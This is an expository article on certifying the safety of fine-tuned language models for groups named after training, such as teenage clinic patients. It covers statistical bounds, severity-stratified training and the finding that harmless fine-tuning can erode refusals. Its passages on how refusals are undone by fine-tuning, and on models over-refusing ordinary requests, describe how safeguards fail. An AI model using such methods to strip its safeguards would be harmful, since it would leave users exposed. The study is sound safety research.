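# Certifying the Safety of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Groups Chosen After Training

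## What does it mean to guarantee a model's safety for a group?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that replies to users' prompts. Developers often fine-tune such a model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of relevant examples. Before release, they test the fine-tuned model for safety and usually publish the average share of test prompts on which it misbehaved, sometimes with separate figures for kinds or degrees of harm defined in advance. The people who later rely on the model tend to care about a more specific group, such as the patients of one hospital or the speakers of one language. Certifying a model for a group means giving those people a limit on how often it fails for that group, and stating how much confidence the evidence supports.

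Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model into a health-support assistant that answers questions about symptoms, medicines and low mood. The assistant passes the company's safety tests. A clinic then asks whether it is safe for patients aged 13 to 17. The company didn't sort its training data or tests by age, so it has no answer ready.

MedGemma, which Google made by training variants of its general Gemma 3 model on medical text and images, is in roughly this position. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports "safe levels of performance" on child safety, content safety and representational harms. A clinic for teenagers could easily misread the child safety result, which refers to content policies, including those on child sexual abuse and exploitation, and has little to do with how the model treats a fifteen-year-old who writes in. Google also tested for general medical harms, but its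 statement about safe levels doesn't mention them, and it used mainly English prompts. Google doesn't conceal any of this, and it tells developers to validate their adapted model on its intended use before they deploy it. The clinic still needs to know what that validation would have to involve.

Clinics have reason to ask whether a chatbot is safe for their young patients. In a national US survey from November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 27.7% among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, and most users had told nobody that they had asked a chatbot. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent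 Health Concerns*, had an investigator pose as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use in conversations with 25 consumer chatbots. Two pediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written which response, rated the responses appropriate in 35 of 75 conversations. General assistants responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations and companion chatbots in 10 of 45. These results are good evidence of a problem with companion chatbots as a type of product, but three simulated conversations per chatbot are not enough to certify any of the 25 as safe.

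A few definitions help explain how the company's tests and the clinic's worry can both be right. A failure is a response that breaks a stated safety criterion, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether a response is a failure. Suppose the company sorted its test questions into three bins by whether the possible harm was minor, moderate or severe. Each bin is a stratum. The teenagers are a group, meaning a subset of users, which the clinic named after training. Their questions fall in all three strata. The deployment distribution is the mix of users, prompts and conversations when the assistant is in use, and the teenagers' share of it is the group's mass, written m.

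Suppose teenagers account for 2% of conversations and get a failing response in 20% of them, while everyone else gets one in 0.5% of theirs. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%. The company can truthfully report a failure rate below 1%, even though the rate for teenagers is 20%.

### The claim as a formula

What the clinic wants is a certificate of this form:

P(failure | G) ≤ τ, with confidence 1 − α.

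Here G is the group, τ (tau) is the highest failure rate the clinic will accept, and α is the risk of error it will tolerate in the testing. The clinic might set τ at 1% and α at 5%. Much the same quantity appears in work on fairness audits. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, who study predictors such as recidivism scores and not language models, define a disparity

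ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ,

the average loss L within the group minus a target θ. If L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the target is τ, then the clinic's certificate is the claim that ε(G) ≤ 0.

The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the assistant's true rate for teenagers is τ or worse, a valid procedure will wrongly certify it at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the assistant is safe. Calculating the chance that it is safe also requires an estimate of how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes this estimate by starting from prior odds.

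The formula leaves a good deal unspecified, beginning with the distribution behind P. A test supports a bound only for the distribution the tester sampled from. Kaur argues that if all the failures lie in a region that the test set almost never covers but users reach constantly, the test can find no failures while the failure rate in use is close to 100%. Ruling this out requires an assumption linking the test distribution to the distribution in use.

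The assumption is easy to get wrong for young users. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Safety scores rose by 8.6 to 46.8% when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and by a further 9.9 to 30.4% when an instruction gave the age. If the clinic's patients rarely mention their age, a test set in which every user mentions it will make the assistant look safer than it is.

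P also involves two kinds of chance, one in which conversation occurs and the other in which reply the model gives. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and bound only the chance in the reply. Kaur gives an example of a published figure that mixes the two. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts. Users receive individual responses, so the relevant figure for them is the share of responses that fail, which nobody can calculate from a count of prompts.

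The guarantee also depends on the judge, who decides what counts as a failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, point out that a request may look harmless until one considers the user's age, circumstances and earlier messages. A judge who sees only the last exchange will pass responses that a pediatrician would not. Automated judges can be much worse. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, ran widely used moderation tools on conversations between young people and chatbots and found F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.73. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky exchanges a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Nazeri and colleagues treat the judge as an oracle, a black box whose verdicts they take as given. That is reasonable for proving a theorem, but if the clinic's judge is the tool that scored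 0.09, its certificate bounds how often that tool raises an alarm rather than how often harm occurs, which is what the clinic wanted to know.

The formula also has no symbol for the configuration, the exact system tested: its weights, numerical precision, system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), tools and filters. Google tested MedGemma without safety filters, for instance, and a clinic would probably add some. Even a minor setting such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, can matter. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% for one small model even at temperature zero, and no temperature removed failures entirely.

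Finally, a certificate has to stop being valid at some point. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a form that makes all of these choices explicit. The deployer files a frozen configuration, a declared mix of uses, a failure threshold, a confidence level, a period of validity and a fallback for when the claim lapses. deVadoss supports the proposal with theory and synthetic simulations and tested no language model, but the form is still useful as a checklist. The clinic, for example, might claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the assistant's conversations with patients aged 13 to 17 contain a failure. Two pediatricians would judge a random sample of the clinic's own traffic. The claim would cover only this version of the assistant, with the clinic's system prompt and filters, and would last six months or until anyone changes the configuration.

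Researchers already write narrower specifications in this style. One in *Lumos* (2025) aims to certify that a model refuses to produce harmful responses throughout a three-turn conversation. It uses 1,000 samples, 95% confidence and an external judge that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Its P is a random walk across a small network of related harmful questions. The resulting certificate would be valid for such walks, but the clinic couldn't use it to judge the model's safety for teenagers.

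### Three things called a guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three things, and the clinic could be offered any of them.

The most ambitious guarantee is a bound that holds for every possible input. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) constructs one. Its motivating example is a health-advice chatbot that a user tricks into helping with tax fraud. The method pairs the capable model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted subject. L generates a response y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the length of the response and k sets the strictness. Otherwise L generates another response, for up to T rounds, after which the system returns a refusal. The chance of releasing y is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y) in any one round, and at most T times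 that over all rounds. G(y) does not depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise this limit.

A bound of this kind automatically covers teenagers and any other group chosen later, but it limits only the probability of individual off-topic responses. Dangerous advice to a fourteen-year-old about a medicine is on topic for a medical model, so the bound does not limit it. Emde and colleagues check the bound on a finite collection of examples, and they acknowledge that the guide model often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In their medical experiment, limiting each off-topic response in the collection to a probability of 1 in 100,000 also made the system reject 15% of good answers and lowered its score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%.

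*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead computes certain bounds for a single prompt. The program explores possible replies, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probability of those the judge accepts, those it rejects and those still unexplored. The true probability of an acceptable reply is at least the accepted total and at most the accepted and unexplored totals combined. These bounds have no sampling error, but they apply to only one prompt. To make a claim about a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues have to sample from it, which makes the claim statistical again.

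At the other end, a developer may set a training objective, either by penalising harmful responses during fine-tuning or by constraining training to keep average harm below a limit, and then describe the model as having safety built in. The objective is only the developer's aim, which the finished model may not have met. Nazeri and colleagues accept that such training makes harmful outputs much rarer but deny that it guarantees their absence. Emde and colleagues add that the evidence for trained-in safeguards is purely empirical, and that users have got round many of them shortly after release.

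That leaves the statistical bound, in which a tester samples conversations, counts failures and infers an upper limit on the failure rate. The bound has a small chance of being wrong and holds only for the distribution sampled. But it can address the clinic's actual question, because the tester can sample conversations with teenagers and a judge can check them for whatever harms concern the clinic.

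### Groups named before and after the audit

The clinic named its group after training had finished. The statistics are still valid, provided that the clinic named the group before anyone looked at the audit data. The tester samples teenagers, counts failures and computes a bound on their failure rate as though the group had been fixed from the start.

Suppose instead that an auditor looks through the results, notices that sixteen-year-olds asking about sleep had no failures, and offers a certificate for them. Among many groups, some will appear safe by luck, and a person searching the results will tend to find those. An ordinary 95% bound accounts for luck within one group but not for the search, so the auditor needs bounds that hold for all the candidate groups at once. Cherian and Candès provide such bounds for predictors, though with wider margins.

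### The simplest bound

For a group named in advance, the easiest case is a test with no failures at all. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate for teenagers is p, and a tester runs n independent tests. The probability that every one comes out clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

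(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this comes to about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The clinic needs 299 clean tests to claim "below 1%", because the exact bound is 0.997% with 299 tests and slightly above 1% with 298. Kaur applies the same formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and finds that a clean run gives a bound of 0.57%.

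A certificate should state whether it uses the one-sided or two-sided version of the formula. Nazeri and colleagues compute a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and so replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.025. With this version, 299 tests without a failure support an upper limit of only 1.23%, and a limit below 1% requires 368 such tests. A single failure also raises the number of tests required.

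The calculation holds only if the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others, so 299 rewordings of a dozen questions carry much less information than 299 independent questions. Kaur is stricter about skilled testers who adapt each attempt to the last reply, and counts a hundred such attempts in one session as one trial.

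All 299 tests have to come from the group. If the company draws 299 conversations from all its users, and teenagers account for 2% of them, about six will involve a teenager. If the assistant passes all six, the company can claim only that it fails teenagers less than 40% of the time.

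## What does training on severity strata guarantee?

The company has no tests on teenagers to show the clinic, but it may have evidence that sounds stronger than a low average failure rate. It sorted its questions into minor, moderate and severe strata, and it could have trained the assistant to keep failures low in each. If the assistant behaves well even on the severe questions, the clinic can infer that it behaves well for some groups of users, but for other groups that inference fails badly. To tell which kind of group teenagers are, the clinic has to know what the company sorted by and what quantity its training method limited.

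### Three meanings of severity

Severity can describe the harm a user requests, the harm in the response, or the condition of the person asking. A request for help poisoning a reservoir is severe even if the model refuses it. A question about the dose of a common painkiller is mild, but a wrong answer may do severe harm. A question about skipping meals before an exam looks mild, and so does a cheerful answer, unless the reader knows that the person asking is fifteen and has an eating disorder.

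*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from Peking University, shows how easily request and response get mixed. It contains 265,000 pairs of questions and answers and sorts the unsafe pairs into three levels. Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and can be put right without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may seriously hurt individuals or do limited damage to groups, and calls for professionals or the government. Severe harm often targets groups, does widespread and lasting damage, and takes national or international resources to repair. By these definitions, a response that led one teenager to serious injury would most naturally count as moderate. A company could therefore have an excellent record on its severe stratum while the harm the clinic fears most falls in another.

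To get questions at every severity level, Ji and colleagues gave a language model the severity rules and asked it for three prompts ranging from minor to severe. However, they attached the severity labels to pairs of question and answer. If a tester sorts by response, everything in the severe stratum is already a failure, and retraining the model moves questions from one stratum to another. A failure rate for each stratum makes sense only if the tester can place a question before the model replies, so the company has to sort questions by the harm they could lead to.

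Sorting cases by severity is also error-prone. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained to assign the levels was right 85% of the time, but it correctly identified only 47% of the minor cases and 64% of the severe ones, so a company that relied on it would assign more than a third of its severe cases to the wrong level.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) assesses requests and responses separately. One grader is given only the prompt and labels its intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. Another rates the harm from the response as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad it could be and how likely it is. For instance, a response that could cause moderate harm can be rated "low" if the harm is unlikely and "moderate" if it has a real chance of happening.

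Yuan and colleagues also show why the request alone is a poor guide. OpenAI's o3 gave details of a circuit for igniting a firework compound when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give them when the wording sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, they changed the training reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, which is zero for severe violations and between zero and one for borderline ones. Among responses to biology-risk prompts that a grader had marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages measure how severe the unsafe responses were, not how often they occurred.

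Neither scale accounts for the user's condition. The question about skipping meals would fall in the same stratum whoever asked it, so the questions from the clinic's teenagers are spread across several strata and mixed with those of other users.

### Limits on the average

Most methods for safer fine-tuning do not set a separate limit for each stratum. They give every response a cost, higher for more harmful ones, and limit some summary of all the costs together. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the average. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn high rewards. Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The judgments of helpfulness train a reward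 model r, and the judgments of harm train a cost model C. The language model then learns to

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and E is the average over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. A further limit keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

An average cost, like an overall failure rate, can be acceptable even when the model does badly with a small group. If the health assistant's average cost is +20 with teenagers, who account for 2% of conversations, and −1 with everyone else, the overall average is −0.58 and the constraint holds.

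Safe RLHF also offers no assurance that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that provides this assurance. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework (Thomas and colleagues, 2019). A Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution with probability at most α, and it may return no solution.

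The developer first splits the prompts into two parts. On one part, the model trains to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic constraint: the average cost plus a margin for sampling error must stay below the limit. The developer then has the trained model respond to n prompts from the part it has not seen and computes an upper bound on its average cost,

U = mean cost + t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution at confidence 1 − α. If U is no higher than the limit, the developer keeps the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This has the structure of the certificate the clinic wants, with a held-out sample, a threshold and a confidence level. But it bounds the average cost over all prompts, so an assistant with a cost of +20 for teenagers could still pass.

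Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on public preference data. With α at 10%, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, and never got an unsafe result. By the formula behind the rule of three, 30 clean runs put the procedure's failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence. This just supports the promised 10%, provided the runs can be treated as independent even though they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment has no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model. In another experiment, on Llama3.2-3B, they tried five increasingly strict limits. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five, but with only one run at each limit, which Chittepu and colleagues call insufficient.

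Their bound, like any bound drawn from a sample, holds only for the mix of prompts sampled, and they warn that users may reword harmful prompts to avoid detection.

A less obvious assumption is that a cost of zero separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues drop those terms and learn costs only from comparisons, which determine the difference between two responses' costs but not the costs themselves. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail.

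### Limits on the bad cases

A limit on average deterioration also does not determine how often severe deterioration occurs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this by construction in *Beyond Average Safety*. For example, suppose fine-tuning leaves 91% of safety examples unchanged and makes the other 9% worse by 1.1 units, where any deterioration above 1 is unacceptable. The average deterioration is 0.099, which satisfies a limit of 0.1 even though 9% of the examples have deteriorated unacceptably.

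Their alternative, a chance constraint, limits the frequency directly. Each of n safety examples pairs a prompt with a known safe response. For example i, let Δᵢ be the drop in the log-probability of that response between the reference model, from which fine-tuning starts, and the fine-tuned one. The constraint is

(number of examples with Δᵢ > d) / n ≤ f,

where d is the largest acceptable deterioration and f is the share of examples that may exceed it.

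Training changes the model in small steps, which usually don't change whether an example counts as 0 or 1, so the count can't guide training. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. With their settings, an example contributes 0 if it has not deteriorated, 1 if it has deteriorated by 0.1 and 2 if it has deteriorated by 0.2, and the average contribution must not exceed 5%. At each step, the algorithm follows the ordinary fine-tuning direction unless that would threaten the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction needed to avoid doing so.

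They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on data in which half the examples were deliberately harmful, then tested each model on 700 new harmful prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 91.0% of the prompts. With the chance constraint, it did so for 77.6%. That rate is still unsafe, but the constraint only limits deterioration, and the reference model had started at 78.6%. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 4B, also stayed close to its starting rate, with 35.0% before constrained fine-tuning and 34.0% after.

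Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that they measure safety on a fixed set of examples, using the probability of a stored response rather than what the model itself writes. They also note that estimates from small batches can let the model break the constraint during training. A limit on frequency, like a limit on the average, can be met even when safety deteriorates for a whole group. If teenagers' prompts made up 5% of the safety examples, every one of them could deteriorate past d without breaking a 5% limit.

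In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) constrain each example separately. They object that a chance constraint treats small and enormous violations alike. Their algorithm gives each training example its own weight, which grows while the model violates that example's limit. They report fewer extreme violations in small models, with little loss of performance.

Training can impose such a limit only on the prompts in the dataset. Hounie and colleagues also relax the limit for individual examples, with a penalty, because some are outliers or conflict with the main task. Rare and difficult prompts are the most likely to need a relaxed limit, and teenagers' prompts may well be among them.

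One can also try to control the whole distribution of costs, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Rank a model's responses from least to most costly, and do the same for the reference model. If the new model's cost is no higher at any position in the ranking, whether at the median, the 90th percentile or anywhere else, statisticians say that its costs are smaller in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. The method, called RAD, adds up the new model's improvements over all positions and requires the total to reach a target κ:

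∫ max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and Q(u) is the cost at position u. A developer can give more weight to some positions, for instance by counting only the worst tenth of responses.

The formula adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose all the reference model's costs are 0, while the new model's are −20 for 95% of responses and +100 for the rest. The total improvement is 0.95 × 20 = 19, well above the target of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, but the costs of the worst 5% of responses have risen from 0 to 100. They state that the guarantee holds only if such deteriorations vanish, and report that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

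The cost model judged responses from Safe RLHF and several versions of RAD trained on Qwen2.5-3B. It rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 97% for the RAD version that counts only the worst tenth of costs, even though that version's average cost was higher. But the unweighted version reached 92%, and one that concentrates on costs around the 90th percentile reached 88%, so the claim that RAD models are "consistently" safer than the baselines is overstated.

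Even a model that completely dominates the reference model can seriously harm a group, because the ranking doesn't include who received each response. Suppose teenagers account for 2% of conversations, and the reference model fails in 2% of conversations, both overall and with teenagers. A new model fails in only 1% of conversations, all with teenagers. The new model is at least as good as the old one at every position in the ranking, but the failure rate for teenagers has risen from 2% to 50%.

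### Limits on the worst stratum

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, does use strata. The developer sorts the training data into labelled bins in advance and trains the model to

minimise over θ the largest of R₁(θ), R₂(θ), …, R_k(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and R_g(θ) is its average loss on bin g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each bin. After every batch it multiplies the weight by exp(η × the bin's loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Bins with high losses therefore count for more in the next step. If the company used minor, moderate and severe questions as its bins, it would be training on severity strata in the most literal sense.

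A low training loss on the worst bin still does not ensure good results on new examples from it. Sagawa and colleagues warned that large networks can memorise every training bin and then do poorly on new examples from the hard ones. They recommended strong regularisation, which discourages memorising. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) similarly found in their experiments that stronger regularisation lowered the loss on new data in all nine of their strata.

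STaR-DRO, a successor to group DRO, sets the weights differently. It tracks a running average of each stratum's loss, so that one unlucky batch matters less. It gives extra weight only to strata that stay hard, and it never lowers any stratum below its normal weight. Fodeh and colleagues tested it on messages between patients and clinicians, where the model had to label each passage by its function, such as sharing a decision or giving information. The nine main labels served as the strata. The test compares the two methods on language models, but it measures labelling accuracy rather than safety. Ordinary group DRO lowered the F1 score for the main labels by an average of 1.91 points on the three smaller Llama models. STaR-DRO raised it on three of the four Llama models and left the smallest almost unchanged.

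### From strata to groups

Training to a target is weaker than testing, so suppose the company goes further and tests each stratum on new questions. It establishes upper limits on the failure rate of 0.2% for minor questions, 0.5% for moderate ones and 2% for severe ones. (For all three to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a somewhat higher confidence of its own.)

These limits cover any new mix of the strata. If the clinic's questions are 80% minor, 15% moderate and 5% severe, its failure rate is at most 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.335%. For a crisis service with a mix of 10%, 30% and 60%, the limit is 1.37%. No mix can take the rate above 2%, the limit for the severe stratum. The guarantee applies even to services that nobody had thought of during training, but only if the questions within each stratum stay the same as those the company tested, and these can easily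 change in real use.

Teenagers break the condition if their severe questions differ from other people's severe questions. Let p be the failure rate in a stratum and m the teenagers' share of that stratum. Let p_G be the failure rate for teenagers within it and p_R the rate for everyone else. Then

p = m × p_G + (1 − m) × p_R.

Since p_R cannot be negative, m × p_G cannot exceed p, and therefore

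p_G ≤ p/m.

Nothing tighter follows from p and m alone, because every failure in the stratum might belong to the group.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 severe prompts and finds 200 failures, a rate of 2%. Of those prompts, 400 come from teenagers, so m is 4% and the limit is 0.02/0.04 = 50%. The assistant reaches that limit if all 200 failures are among the teenagers' prompts. The 2% rate is also consistent with no failures among the teenagers' prompts. The assistant could fail on every prompt from a group with 200 prompts or fewer. To lower the teenagers' limit to 1% this way, the company would have to cut the failure rate across the whole stratum to 0.04%, or four failures in 10,000 prompts.

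One might hope that figures for three strata would pin down the teenagers' rate better than a single average does. They usually don't. Let w_s be the share of all questions that fall in stratum s, p_s the failure rate there, m_s the teenagers' share of that stratum, and M their share of all questions. The fraction of teenagers' questions that fall in stratum s is w_s × m_s/M. Weighting each stratum's limit, p_s/m_s, by that fraction and adding up gives

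Σ (w_s × m_s/M) × (p_s/m_s) = (Σ w_s × p_s)/M.

The teenagers' shares of the separate strata cancel, leaving the overall failure rate divided by M, the teenagers' share of all questions. With the clinic's mix of questions and an M of 4%, the limit on the teenagers' failure rate is 0.335%/0.04, or about 8.4%, whether or not the questions are sorted by severity. Sorting lowers this limit only if a stratum contains more failures than questions from teenagers, because their failure rate within a stratum cannot exceed 100%.

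### Does training on hard cases help everyone?

A defender of severity training can fairly argue that 50% is a worst case and that models seldom fail so unevenly. A model that learns to handle the hardest questions may get better at recognising distress or withholding dangerous detail, and those skills should help people in every group, including groups nobody has labelled.

Some evidence supports this. Fodeh and colleagues found that STaR-DRO reduced the loss on new data in 70 of 72 combinations of model and stratum, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the other two, both in one Gemma model, the loss rose by 9.0% and 3.3%. The gains were therefore not confined to the worst stratum. But the method had trained on these strata, and a lower loss need not mean fewer mistakes. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, ordinary group DRO cut the average loss across strata by 8%, while the F1 score for the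 main labels fell by 2.11 points.

Results on safety itself follow the same pattern, with exceptions. Yuan and colleagues' training method penalises responses by severity, which makes it the closest of these methods to what the company might do. In their controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, safety held steady or improved in most combinations of harm category and intent, but fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF in eight categories of harm, none of which had its own constraint in training. HC-RLHF did at least as well in all eight, but the reported percentages imply only 83 prompts, or about ten per category.

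The RAD experiments include a harder test on HarmBench, a public set of adversarial prompts not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version of RAD that puts exponentially more weight on the worst costs beat Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons, lost in 19.9% and tied in the rest. The unweighted version lost slightly more often than it won. Giving the worst costs more weight may well have helped on unfamiliar prompts, but another version that does so also lost slightly more often than it won.

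These comparisons all sort results by the kind of request or message, but the clinic cares about who is asking. An assistant could improve in every category of question and still do badly with fifteen-year-olds who write in slang and never mention their age. The evidence gives the clinic some reason to think a failure rate of 50% is unlikely, but it doesn't establish a lower maximum. To establish one, someone has to pick out the teenagers' 400 prompts and count the failures.

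## Does a safety result survive fine-tuning?

Suppose the company does count the failures among the teenagers' prompts, and the assistant passes. A few months later it fine-tunes the assistant again, this time on recent questions about medicines. Nothing in the new data is harmful, and the clinic would like to keep its certificate. Whether a safety result still holds after fine-tuning also matters earlier, when a company builds on somebody else's model and wants to rely on its published safety results.

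### Harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones. They concluded that even a model with impeccable safety training might not stay safe after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that tested only its assistant's subject knowledge could easily have missed the problem.

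Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm mostly intact and disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal. They translated the model's internal state into words, layer by layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew in the later layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could reduce compliance by 50% without further training. If they are right, a small update can either undo or restore a refusal.

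The choice of harmless data matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 ordinary questions and answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public dataset. Fine-tuning on the originals changed the model's harm score only from 1.01 to 1.00. The researchers then reworded the questions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, but kept the harmless answers, so fine-tuning trained the model to answer where it would otherwise have refused. The model initially refused 88% of the questions in the most extreme set, and fine-tuning on that set raised the harm score to 2.03.

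A health company's data may well have this property, because teenagers' questions about overdoses or self-harm can sound alarming, and the right response is often a helpful answer. But knowing the dataset isn't enough to tell whether a safety result will survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 100 Alpaca examples, and in their case that was enough to make it comply instead of refusing.

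### One recipe, many models

Fine-tuning a model twice with the same data and settings can produce different failure rates. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and a similar dataset called Dolly. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data and repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They then gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and used an automated judge to count how many it fulfilled.

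Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from chance in the replies, because a single checkpoint's score varied across five tests by Fraser and colleagues. The scores still differed at temperature zero, where they attribute all the variation to the seed.

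Other choices also affected the scores. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Llama lost much less of its safety when it trained on its own answers to the same questions instead of the answers in the datasets. This suggests that the loss comes mostly from the new content rather than from the training process itself. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what these were or whether they will stay in place.

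Testing one checkpoint gives little evidence about the next, as the formula behind the rule of three shows. Treat each training run as a trial, and call the run bad if the resulting model exceeds the clinic's limit. One good run shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 95% of runs are bad. Five good runs lower that bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%, even if the company can tell without error which runs are good. Testing the checkpoint that the clinic will use takes far less work.

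### Where the damage falls

The evidence on kinds of harm is too thin to show that fine-tuning weakens safety evenly, which the company would need to know before applying the overall loss to every group. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data gave harmful responses in several categories, but the usual benchmarks can't measure each category precisely. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, and ten clean results leave an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harmful responses in a category. Fine-tuning can also make harmful responses more severe. Among the hate-speech requests that Mistral fulfilled, fine-tuning on Dolly made the text more toxic on average and more variable, whereas the toxicity of Llama's responses changed much less.

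The evidence on languages is better. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six models on each language with three seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the three smallest models complied with, before and after fine-tuning on the Hindi examples.

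| Model | English, before | English, after | Hindi, before | Hindi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The same data made Gemma less safe in both English and Hindi, and Llama less safe in English but safer in Hindi. Qwen appears to have become much safer, but it was also less likely to carry out ordinary requests, so it may simply be a worse model.

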